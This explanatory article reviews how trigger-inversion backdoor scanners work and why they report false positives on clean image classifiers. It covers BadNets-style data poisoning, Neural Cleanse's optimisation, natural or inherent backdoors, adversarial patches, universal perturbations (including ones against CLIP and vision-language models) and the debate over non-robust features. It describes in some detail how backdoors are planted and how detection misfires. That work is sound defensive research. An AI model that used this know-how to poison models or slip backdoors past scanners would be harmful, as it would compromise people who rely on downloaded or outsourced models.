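# False positives from natural backdoor-like features in clean image classifiers

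## What does a trigger-inversion scanner look for, and what is a false positive?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as animal species or kinds of road sign. Whoever controls its training can plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier give an answer the attacker chose when a picture carries a particular pattern. It still handles ordinary pictures correctly. Scanners search trained classifiers for such patterns. They also find them in classifiers that nobody has tampered with, and can then report a backdoor that isn't there, which is a false positive.

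In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues searched for a backdoor trigger in a classifier downloaded from Keras, a neural network software library. The classifier sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. After about four minutes, the search found a pattern of 822 pixels, less than 2% of the picture. When the pattern was pasted onto loggerhead turtle photographs that the search had not used, the classifier labelled 70% of them "kangaroo". Probably nobody planted this response, since Tao and colleagues describe the model as normally trained. But a user who didn't know how the model was trained could not rule out a planted backdoor from the pattern's size or success rate.

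### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, computes a probability for each class, and outputs the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, often millions of them, so that its outputs match the labels on a set of example pictures as closely as possible. The weights pick up whatever regularities the examples contain, so an attacker who can change the examples can add another regularity, an attack called data poisoning.

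Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of American street signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of stop signs in training photographs, changed the labels of those signs to "speed limit", and trained a network on the altered and ordinary photographs together. The network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean photographs. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tests such a network on ordinary pictures finds nothing wrong, so the attack threatens people who outsource training or download a finished model.

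The yellow square is the trigger, the pattern or change that activates a backdoor. Speed-limit signs are the target class, which the backdoored model assigns to pictures carrying the trigger. Stop signs are the victim class, which those pictures really belong to. A universal trigger works on pictures of all classes, while a label-specific trigger works on pictures of a single victim class. A trigger's strength is usually measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of pictures carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. The ASR depends on which pictures are tested. The 70% in the kangaroo case was measured on turtles, so the same pattern may not make the model classify a teapot as a kangaroo.

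### Working back from the model to the trigger

The user of a suspicious model does not know the trigger, but he has the model and can usually find some clean pictures. Trigger inversion needs no more than that. It optimises a pattern, using the model itself, until the pattern sends clean pictures to a given class. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, gave the method its standard form in 2019, and most later scanners of this type build on theirs. For one class $t$, the search tries to solve

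$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p)\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $x$ is a picture from the clean set $X$. The pattern $p$ is a full-size picture that holds the colours of the candidate trigger. The mask $m$ has a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position. At 0 the original pixel stays, at 1 the pattern's pixel replaces it, and in between the two blend. The sign $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so $(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger pasted on. The classifier is $f$, and the loss $\ell$ is small when $f$ gives class $t$ a high probability. The last term, $\|m\|_1$, is the sum of the mask's entries, which is roughly the trigger's area in pixels. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a small mask matters relative to a low loss.

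The classifier's weights stay fixed. The search changes only $m$ and $p$, in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the total. A larger patch misleads the classifier more easily, which lowers one term, but its size raises the other. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the run so that the search made the pattern as small as it could while still misleading the classifier on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

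Every class has some trigger that works. If every entry of $m$ is 1, the pasted picture is just $p$, so any photograph that the classifier recognises as a kangaroo is a trigger for the kangaroo class. Finding a trigger is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, and only its size can be. The user also doesn't know which class an attacker would have targeted. For both reasons, Wang and colleagues repeat the search for every class, compare the sizes, and use an outlier rule to flag any class whose trigger is abnormally small. On a face recogniser for 1,283 people, this took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all.

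That procedure covers only universal triggers. To look for label-specific triggers, a scanner has to search every ordered pair of victim and target classes, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 999,000 pairs. At four minutes per pair, searching them all would take more than seven years. Tao and colleagues tried eight random pairs.

### From a small pattern to an attacker

Wang and colleagues argue that if an attacker has planted a trigger that sends every picture to class $t$, the smallest pattern that does this cannot be larger than the attacker's trigger. This is true by definition. They add the empirical claim that reaching any other class takes a far larger pattern, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden keeps the trigger small. The attacked class should therefore stand out for its small pattern. They conclude that a significant outlier "represents a real trigger" and that its class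 is the attacker's target.

A small planted trigger guarantees that a small pattern exists, but the scanner relies on the converse, that a small pattern implies a planted trigger. This holds only if training on clean data never leaves one class much easier to reach than the rest. The search objective does not test that condition, because it includes only the finished classifier and some clean images, not the training data or the history of the weights. The search measures how easily a class can be reached, so two models with quite different histories can give the same reading.

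In 2019 the evidence for the missing step was thin. Wang and colleagues compared six backdoored models with their clean counterparts, and no clean model crossed the threshold. Two of the six had the same clean counterpart, so the comparison seems to have covered only five clean models. There was also a known reason for doubt, since Gu and colleagues had mentioned two years earlier universal perturbations that fool an untampered model on many different images. Wang and colleagues nonetheless separated backdoors from adversarial attacks (changes that somebody computes after training to fool an untampered model) on the grounds that an adversarial change works on one image and fails on others.

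The reported size depends on the search as well as on the model, because the optimisation can get stuck and return a pattern that may be much larger than the smallest one that exists. For turtles and kangaroos, Neural Cleanse returned a pattern spread over about 27,000 pixels, more than half the picture, with an ASR of only 28%. For the same classifier and pair of classes, Tao and colleagues found the 822-pixel pattern, roughly thirty times smaller, using a variant that drops the mask and penalises changes to individual pixels directly.

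A better search can detect backdoors that a weaker one misses. Tao and colleagues tried theirs on four public models with backdoors triggered by warping the image. It flagged all four, while Neural Cleanse had flagged none. But a search that finds smaller planted triggers can also find smaller patterns in clean models, as theirs did.

### What counts as a false positive

A false positive is most often a clean model that a scanner reports as backdoored. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe one in *EX-RAY*. It comes from TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested scanners on large collections of models. The evaluators built these collections, so they knew which models had backdoors. Model #123 of the second round had none. It classified artificial traffic signs, and two of its classes were blue octagons that differed in the small symbol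 at the centre. ABS, another inversion scanner, recovered a pattern that looked like one class's symbol and changed the classifier's answer when it appeared on the other sign. ABS and Neural Cleanse both reported the model as backdoored. The response is hard to call a defect, since the symbol distinguishes the two signs.

A scanner can also correctly identify a model as backdoored but flag harmless classes along with the attacker's target. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor with one target class in their 1,283-person face recogniser, and Neural Cleanse flagged that class and 23 harmless ones. In another backdoored face model, with 2,622 classes, it flagged the true target and one harmless class. Wang and colleagues did not consider this a problem in practice, because the extra classes are easier to reach than the rest and their repair method can treat every flagged class. This seems reasonable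 if the aim is repair, but an investigator trying to identify the attacker's target in the first model would still have 24 candidates.

Scoring only the scanner's verdict on the model hides this second kind of error. A scanner that missed the planted trigger and flagged the model because of a harmless class would still count as successful.

A false negative is the opposite mistake, a backdoored model that passes as clean. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, lists "miss" and "false negative" separately but defines both this way. Reducing false negatives can increase false positives. Planted triggers can be large, and as Liu and colleagues point out, a scanner that allows for large patterns to catch them will also find more such patterns in clean models.

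In work on attacks, "false positive" can also mean that a harmless object accidentally sets off a planted backdoor, an error that involves no scanner. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues put their trigger in the corner of pictures of handwritten digits, after checking that the corner was always dark in the originals. In the experiments in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), which used a bandana as a trigger, adding correctly labelled photographs of people in other bandanas made such accidents rarer.

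### Natural, inherent, trojan, vulnerability

A clean model is a classifier whose training data and weights nobody tampered with. An injected backdoor is behaviour that an attacker planted; "Trojan" is another word for backdoor. When a clean model shows the same kind of behaviour, Liu and colleagues call it a natural backdoor and the pattern that triggers it a natural trigger. Tao, Wang and colleagues use the term "natural backdoor vulnerabilities" in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022). Largely the same group, Tao, Cheng and colleagues, switched to "inherent" in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024).

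Papers define natural backdoors, natural triggers and natural vulnerabilities in overlapping but different ways. For Tao and colleagues, in the 2022 paper on vulnerabilities, a backdoor, whether injected or natural, needs one fixed transformation that changes the model's prediction for most images of the victim class while people still see the original class. Liu and colleagues use a looser definition. If 80% of an image is replaced with an image of another class, they are willing to call the replaced area a natural trigger, although a person would probably no longer see the original class. Reese and colleagues define a natural vulnerability as input features that, when altered in a specific way, change the predicted label but not the true class. Their working definition does not require the wrong predictions to fall in any particular target class. Counts of natural backdoors from different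 papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Reese and colleagues chose the word "vulnerability" because "Trojan", they argue, implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model, and brittleness or a spurious feature is no evidence of that. Their executive summary does, however, use "Natural Trojans". The choice of word matters because a scanner's report is in effect an accusation against whoever trained the model. Tao and colleagues use the same word by analogy with ordinary software, where programmers unintentionally leave bugs that attackers exploit.

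Liu and colleagues argue in *EX-RAY* that an alarm over a clean model is a serious mistake, because the user's response should depend on where the backdoor came from. In their view, a model with an injected backdoor is malicious and nobody should use it, whereas a user can keep a model with a natural one and take care, and its makers deserve no blame. Tao and colleagues answer that an attacker who has the clean model and a few sample pictures can exploit the natural trigger just as well as a planted one. All six *EX-RAY* researchers also signed this later paper, and the two papers address different questions. *EX-RAY* is concerned with whether somebody tampered with the model, and the later paper with whether somebody could exploit it. An alarm can therefore be a false positive for tampering and still be a correct warning that the model is exploitable.

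## Can a small patch push a clean classifier towards one class?

Even before the first trigger-inversion scanner, there was reason to doubt that a small pattern implies an attacker tampered with the classifier. In 2016, researchers found that a single faint perturbation can make a clean network misclassify most images. In 2017, they found that a visible patch can also do this, and can make the network predict a chosen class.

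### One change for every picture

Earlier attacks on untampered classifiers computed a separate change for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$ that they could add to any picture $x$. It had to satisfy two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

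Here $\hat k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives $x$. The first condition keeps the change faint. In one set of experiments, no colour value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The second condition requires the label to change to any other label for at least a share $1-\delta$ of all pictures.

The search starts from $v=0$ and takes the pictures in a collection one at a time. If adding $v$ already changes a picture's label, the search goes on to the next picture. Otherwise it computes the smallest further change that moves the picture across a class boundary, adds this to $v$, and cuts $v$ back if it exceeds the limit. It goes through the collection repeatedly until $v$ changes enough of the labels.

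Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this search on six ImageNet networks with 10,000 training pictures, then tested the results on 50,000 other pictures. With the limit of 10, the perturbation changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a search on only 500 pictures (one for every two classes) still gave a perturbation that changed more than 30% of the labels. When they shuffled the pictures and searched again, they got a different perturbation that also worked.

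The perturbed pictures were spread unevenly over the 1,000 classes, even though the search had no target class. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ whenever most pictures of class $i$ received label $j$ under the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and in each cluster most of them led to one label. They call these dominant labels and hypothesize that such labels occupy large regions in the space of possible pictures, so that a push in many directions ends up in one of them.

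Dominant labels are a problem for a scanner because they mean that pictures can be pushed into a few classes of a clean network more easily than into the rest. But this evidence comes from one network and from a faint change spread over the whole picture. The class that pictures move into most easily under such a change may not be the one that requires the smallest patch.

### A sticker with a target class

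Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on faintness and added a target. Their attack replaces part of the picture outright with a patch $p$, and finds the patch by solving

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr\big(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\big]$$

The target class is $\hat y$, and $A(p,x,l,t)$ is picture $x$ with patch $p$ rotated or rescaled by $t$ and pasted at place $l$. Because the average runs over random pictures, places and transformations, a patch scores well only if it works in almost any position and on almost any background.

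Brown and colleagues printed such a patch and laid it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch and "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. They also pasted patches digitally at random places on ImageNet pictures, using 400 pictures for each patch size. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary picture of a toaster, because "toaster" is a reasonable label for a picture that contains one. The ordinary picture was far less effective than the optimised patches at producing the "toaster" label.

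How small such a patch can be depends on what it has to do. Brown and colleagues point out that their patch has to be much larger than a change that only needs to cause some wrong label on one particular picture. For that easier task, other researchers had found that changing a single pixel was enough for most pictures in CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes). The case of one victim class and one target class, which corresponds to the label-specific trigger, lies between these two. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) let the attacker choose both classes for a universal perturbation. Earlier universal perturbations did not fix the source class or the resulting label.

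Targeted patches and injected triggers are both fixed patterns that make a classifier output the attacker's chosen class when pasted onto a picture. The attacker with the yellow square chose the pattern first and then trained the network to respond to it, while Brown and colleagues searched for a pattern that finished networks already responded to. Searching gives an attacker less control over how the pattern looks, though Brown and colleagues disguised a patch as a tie-dyed peace sign and kept much of its effect.

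Trigger inversion is the same kind of search, so a scanner run on a clean model makes adversarial patches.

### How common are such triggers in clean models?

The 2016 and 2017 demonstrations covered a few networks. In a 2024 paper on inherent backdoors, Tao and colleagues searched 54 downloaded models for natural counterparts of the triggers attackers plant.

Their definition of a backdoor vulnerability has four parts. The model must classify ordinary inputs accurately, which they call functionality. Exploitability means that inputs carrying the trigger get the target label, and trigger uniformity that one and the same transformation $g$ achieves this for most inputs of the victim class. A single condition covers both:

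$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{victim class}}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x)),\,y_t\big)\big]\ \le\ \tau$$

As in Neural Cleanse, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss. The target class is $y_t$, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. For a universal trigger, the average is taken over all classes. The fourth part, human perception stability, requires that people still assign the altered input to its original class. They may notice the trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

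The last part needs a function that classifies pictures as people do. Nobody has one, so Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on distance, $\Phi(h(g(x)),h(x))\le\beta$, where $h$ turns the picture into a representation that suits the trigger and $\Phi$ measures how far the trigger moves that representation. For a patch, the distance is the number of changed pixels. For a colour filter, which changes every pixel, it is the distance between features computed by a second network. The limit $\beta$ comes from the attack literature, so a natural trigger counts only if it is no larger than the injected trigger it imitates.

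For each kind of trigger, the search then minimises the loss above plus a penalty proportional to $[\Phi/\beta]^b$ with $b>1$, which rises steeply as the trigger approaches its permitted size. Neural Cleanse keeps shrinking the pattern for as long as it still works, whereas the search by Tao and colleagues only keeps the trigger within the limit, so the triggers it returns may be larger than necessary.

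Tao and colleagues picked 20 ImageNet models at random from PyTorch's official site and 20 CIFAR-10 models from two popular public repositories. They also tested 14 models that classify film reviews or news items. They assumed that models from these trusted sources were clean, and it is unlikely that all 54 were poisoned. On the image models, they tried five or six random target classes for universal triggers and three to five random pairs of classes for label-specific ones. Each trigger search used 300 images for an ImageNet model and 100 for a CIFAR-10 model, or several thousand if the trigger has to change from image to image. They then measured the ASR on the whole test set, or on all test images of the victim class.

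In the most striking case, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, made a clean VGG16 assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to one class. The injected patch used for comparison, from a poisoned ImageNet model, covers 4.6%, or about 48 by 48 pixels, roughly five times the area.

The papers give an attack success rate (ASR) for each of eleven kinds of trigger on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The averages below for universal triggers come from Tao and colleagues, and those for label-specific triggers come from the 2022 preprint by Tao and colleagues.

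| Natural counterpart of | What the planted trigger does to a picture | Universal, average ASR | Label-specific, average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | pastes a fixed pattern at a fixed place | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| Dynamic | pastes a pattern whose look and place depend on the picture | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware | changes a few pixels, in a shape and colour generated for each picture | 57.73% | 46.99% |
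| Composite | combines the picture with half of another | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| WaNet | warps the picture slightly | 31.50% | 44.50% |
| Invisible | adds faint noise that encodes a string | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Blend | overlays a faint drawing or random pattern | 86.39% | 94.67% |
| Reflection | adds a second picture as if reflected in glass | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| SIG | adds faint stripes | 68.65% | 73.45% |
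| Filter | applies a photo filter | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| DFST | changes the style, for instance to sunrise light | 89.78% | 96.64% |

The figures for universal patches range from 75.89% to 95.54% across the 20 models, compared with the 10% that Tao and colleagues give for random guessing. WaNet is the exception among the eleven. They argue that its rate is low because such fine distortions of lines do not occur in the real world, so a model never learns features that a warp could exploit. That may be right, but a low ASR shows only that this search found nothing better, and the search imitated the warp with a trainable network layer rather than warping pictures directly. In the search's favour, the preprint reports that the same searches recovered working triggers from models with planted backdoors.

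Tao and colleagues found at least one natural backdoor in every model they tested, including language models. In the language models, inserting ten words or fewer always gave an attack success rate above 80%. They found 315 backdoors in total, just under six per model.

### What the 315 natural backdoors amount to

The ASRs for universal triggers in the table are each model's highest ASR among the target classes tried, averaged over models, so they can hide failures on other classes. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues altered the frequencies that make up a picture, a kind of trigger that none of the planted attacks they studied had used. The preprint reports ASRs above 90% for the CIFAR-10 models and above 80% for the ImageNet models, but the search failed for two of the five pairs of classes.

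The patch results show a similar mismatch. The label-specific average, 94.52%, is higher than the universal one, yet the preprint describes label-specific patches on these same models as generally weaker. Both can be true if label-specific patches work very well for some pairs of classes and poorly for others, so that the best pair looks better than the typical one. The evidence for universal patches is more consistent. The preprint reports that almost all of them exceed 80% on the CIFAR-10 models, and the 2024 paper describes the ImageNet models in the same words. Because the target classes were drawn at random, this is good evidence that patches work for many classes of a clean network.

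The results of Tao and colleagues establish that small natural patches are common, but they are weaker evidence that a scanner would raise an alarm. Neural Cleanse flags only classes whose smallest trigger is unusually small for that model. If every class in a clean model were about equally easy to reach, it would flag none, however vulnerable the model might be. Their search doesn't show how much trigger size varies between the classes of one model, because it keeps all triggers below a common limit and doesn't look for the smallest one per class.

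The limits are open to some doubt because each comes from a published attack. If attackers had chosen larger triggers, more natural ones would have qualified in the same models. This matters little for the VGG16 patch, which is far below its limit, but a great deal for the composite trigger, which may replace half the picture. Tao and colleagues call its near-perfect ASR unsurprising, since half a picture from another class is very likely to change the label. In one of their examples, the left half of the recovered trigger resembles part of an airplane. A person would probably not still see the original class in the other half, but this was judged by the distance limit rather than by asking people. A classifier that labels a picture "airplane" when half an airplane is visible hardly has a hidden flaw. The same applies to Brown and colleagues' control, a picture of a real toaster, although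 that control worked badly.

Tao and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors with a high ASR. ABS, the scanner that took one traffic-sign symbol for a trigger, found 53, and Pixel, the search behind the kangaroo pattern, found 65. All of these triggers are patches, whereas the 315 include overlays, faint noise and filters, which the older scanners do not look for. Tao and colleagues present the difference as a sign of how general their own method is, but a fair comparison would count patches only. The 24, 53 and 65 are counts of working triggers that the scanners recovered, not of clean models that they reported as backdoored, so they are not false positives in the usual sense.

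In a 2022 preprint, Tao and colleagues reported 315 natural backdoors in 56 models, with at least one in every model. Two of the models work on program code, one comparing compiled programs and the other predicting function names. The 2024 paper drops these two models but still counts 315 backdoors. Either the earlier total left out the backdoors in the code models, or the later total includes some that the earlier one didn't. A difference of a few would change nothing important, but the figure is better read as "several hundred".

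Tao and colleagues distinguish inherent backdoors from universal perturbations because the latter have no target label and allow only small changes to each pixel. But Brown and colleagues' patch has a target label and is not limited to small pixel changes. The patch results therefore extend a phenomenon known since 2017 to many more models and add a size comparison with planted triggers. The filter and style triggers differ more from the earlier work.

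### Transformers and CLIP

All 40 image models in this study are convolutional networks, which process images with small local filters. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which split the image into tiles and let every tile influence every other. Tao and colleagues trained one transformer on CIFAR-10 and found a label-specific trigger from class 5 to class 3 (dog to cat in the standard numbering) with an ASR of 80.40%, but this result covers only one small model and one pair of rather similar classes.

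Patches also affect larger transformers, though unevenly. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches designed for convolutional networks on several transformers, and success rates ranged from 40.04% to over 99%. The lowest rate was for a model pre-trained on the large ImageNet-21k dataset, while its counterpart with ordinary ImageNet pre-training reached 66.40%. The low rates may understate how well patches would work if they were found by searching on the transformers themselves.

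CLIP-type classifiers learn from captioned pictures to turn images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. They classify a picture by picking the class name whose embedding is closest to the picture's, so an attacker can use any text as the target. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) compute a universal perturbation that pulls the embeddings of all pictures towards that of the chosen text. Their main experiments change each colour value by at most 12 on a scale of 0 to 255. They report that such perturbations, computed on a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders, also mislead encoders outside the pool.

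In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) computed a targeted universal perturbation from one public CLIP model, the class names and an unrelated set of pictures, without access to the target classifiers. Across 85 models and four datasets, the ASR on normally trained models reached up to 99.4% for CIFAR-10 and up to 85.1% for ImageNet. These are again best cases, and the perturbation covers the whole picture. Still, one fixed perturbation computed from CLIP made ImageNet models assign most pictures to a chosen class, so whatever it exploits cannot be specific to a single network.

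The most recent measurement of small patches on such models is in *InfraPatch* (2026), which attacked vision-language models adapted to infrared pictures. On filtered sets of test pictures, optimised grey patches gave a targeted attack success rate (ASR) above 91% on all four classifiers. Patches without optimised values never produced the target class, so covering part of the picture was not enough. For LLaVA, one of the four, the ASR had already reached its maximum when the patch covered about 3% of the picture. But the experiments do not establish that one patch works across pictures, which it must do to count as a trigger rather than an adversarial example.

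## Why do normally trained classifiers respond to such patches?

A classifier learns to use whatever features of its training images help separate the classes. If a small detail distinguishes two classes, a small patch showing that detail can change the predicted label. This easily explains some natural triggers, but others look like noise, and researchers still disagree about what classifiers respond to in them.

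### Classes that differ in one detail

Liu and colleagues found a natural trigger of 25 by 25 pixels in a clean ImageNet classifier. When they placed this patch in the top left corner of hummingbird pictures, the classifier labelled 78% of them "junco", a small songbird. The enlarged patch looks like a junco's eye and beak. These features are good evidence of a junco in ordinary photographs, and ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier to discount them when they appear in a corner next to a whole hummingbird.

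The blue octagons in TrojAI's clean model #123 differ only in their central symbol, so the classifier must use that symbol to tell the signs apart. Better training would therefore not remove the response to it. A scanner can't easily distinguish the symbol from a planted trigger by size, because the polygons used as triggers in the same round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels.

Liu and colleagues call natural triggers between similar classes inevitable. They suspect that triggers between classes that don't look alike come from the training data, where some feature may appear too often.

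Similarity between classes can't be the whole explanation. A loggerhead turtle looks nothing like a kangaroo, yet a small pattern made a classifier label most of the turtle images as kangaroos. And the patch that made a classifier assign almost all of ImageNet's validation images to one class must have worked on most of the 1,000 classes, few of which can resemble the target.

### Models trained on the same pictures

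Tao and colleagues tested whether natural triggers come from the training data. If they do, a trigger found on some models should also work on others trained on the same pictures. The researchers downloaded eight CIFAR-10 models with different architectures (layouts of network layers) and searched for four triggers, two patches and two style changes. Each trigger had to work on three of the models at once, so that it wouldn't fit the quirks of a single model. For each kind, one trigger had to make the models classify pictures of every class as cat (class 3), and the other had to do so only for pictures of dogs (class 5).

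On the five models left out of the search, most of these triggers still had an ASR above 70%. The universal style trigger did worse on three of these models, but still changed the predictions for about half the test images.

For a second test, Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training pictures. They searched each model for a patch, using the same pair of classes, and then tried every patch on every model:

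| ASR when tried on | Patch from model 0 | Patch from model 1 | Patch from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.20% | 85.90% | 81.60% |
| Model 1 | 93.20% | 91.80% | 80.90% |
| Model 2 | 96.30% | 91.50% | 93.10% |

The patch from model 0 worked slightly better on model 2 than on model 0 itself. All three patches consisted mostly of blue pixels. Separate searches on three separately trained networks produced similar patterns, which is hard to attribute to chance in the weights.

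However, the three networks are less independent than they look, because they learned largely from the same examples. Two random 80% samples share, on average, four fifths of their pictures. Both experiments also use only CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues did not run the stricter test of comparing models trained on different photographs of the same ten classes. They name dataset composition as the primary cause in their list of findings, but call the dataset "an important factor" when they discuss the experiments. The second description fits the evidence better.

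Some evidence suggests that the cause is not specific to one dataset. Xu and colleagues computed a perturbation from CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, and it also worked on ImageNet classifiers. But the perturbation covered the whole image, so this is weak evidence about small patches.

### Architecture and training settings

Tao and colleagues also made triggers on two models from one family and tested them on models from the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families, all of which are convolutional networks. Triggers generally worked better within their own family. The ResNet patches kept a high ASR on some models from other families, such as VGG19 and DenseNet-121, but did poorly on the two VGG models with the fewest layers. The label-specific patch transferred best across architectures, and Tao and colleagues believe this patch comes from the data.

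The gap is wider between convolutional networks and the vision transformer that they trained on CIFAR-10. Their search on ResNet-50 returned what look like random pixels, and these triggers rarely worked on the transformer. The search on the transformer returned a dog-to-cat trigger with visible cat features, which had an ASR of 80.40% on the transformer and 72.40% on ResNet-50. The difference makes sense if every network that learns the task has to recognise some cat features, while the noise pattern depends on something that only convolutional networks detect.

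To test the effect of the training procedure, Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, changing one setting at a time, and applied the triggers from the eight-model experiment. Smaller batches (the groups of pictures a network processes between weight updates) lowered the ASRs by around 20%, though most triggers still worked on about half the pictures or more. Switching to Adam, a different optimiser, affected the universal patch, and changing the learning-rate schedule affected the universal style trigger. The number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the weight decay made little difference.

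The experiment tested retrained networks with triggers found on earlier ones. A lower ASR shows that a retrained network responds less to those triggers, but it might respond just as strongly to others. Only a new search on each retrained network could settle that, so the experiment probably understates how well natural triggers survive a change of settings.

### Useful features that people cannot see

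Similarity between classes does not explain why a noise-like pattern works on several networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary pictures contain features that people cannot make out but that predict the class well, even on new pictures. In their account, faint adversarial changes work by altering these features, so the network is responding to real evidence that people don't use. The same explanation may extend to the noise-like pattern.

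They define a feature as a function $\phi$ that computes a number from a picture $x$. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, there are two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

A feature is useful if the first condition holds for some $\rho>0$, which means that its value tends to agree with the label. It is also robust if the second condition holds for some $\gamma>0$, which means that its value still agrees with the label on average after the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, such as all changes too faint to see. Standard training uses any useful feature to lower the error, whether or not the feature is robust.

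To show that useful non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, altered the picture faintly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look ordinary but wrongly labelled. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of the normal test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original pictures.

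In a second version, every class got one fixed wrong label, so that all cats, for example, were labeled deer. The visible features were now misleading, because a network that learned from the shape of the cats would label the cats in the test set as deer. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so the faint changes must have carried information that also holds for real pictures of the new class.

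This would also explain transfer. Networks that learn from similar pictures tend to pick up the same useful features, so a change that alters those features works on all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the second collection, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often adversarial pictures made for the ResNet-50 also fooled standard networks of that architecture.

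### Some adversarial changes are only defects

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed image changes that pushed one network towards the target class while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, kept giving the right label. These changes succeeded on the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but on a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Changes found by the usual search succeeded 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new changes, the resulting network classified 2.5% of the normal test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for the usual changes.

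Nakkiran also built a data set in which every picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost all test pictures after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after one pass over the data. Its weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, since the pictures contain no fragile pattern.

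Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept both results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They say they never meant that all adversarial changes come from useful features, or that the data set alone is responsible. They also point out that the changes that did not transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. The disagreement is therefore about what share of adversarial changes comes from useful features and what share from defects. Nakkiran thinks this depends on how one searches for the changes, because the standard method finds features even though defects are also plentiful.

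Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often successful attacks exploit defects of the attacked network. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether four copies, trained from different random starts, reacted to the same altered pictures. One can attribute a change to a defect of the attacked network if it moved the copies' combined output by less than a tenth of the usual distance between clean pictures of the two classes. By that standard, defects accounted for 39.6% of the successful changes when each colour value could move by at most 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, 14.5% when the limit was 5, and 0.2% when it was 8.

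If that trend extends to patches, which replace pixels outright, few natural triggers are defects of a single network. Crawford and colleagues didn't test patches, but another of their results supports the same conclusion. They made changes meant not to transfer to other networks, then slightly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures. About 86% went back to their original label, while ordinary adversarial pictures kept the target label 95.1% of the time. A trigger must work on many different pictures, which vary far more than this.

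Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are useful. They built data sets containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them by four methods. One method used labels, and the other three learned without them by matching altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts or removing noise. They compared each network with one trained by the same method on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79.1% of the normal accuracy under every method, while those trained on non-robust features kept only 30.7% under the worst method. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts tied to the learning method and compare them to backdoor patterns.

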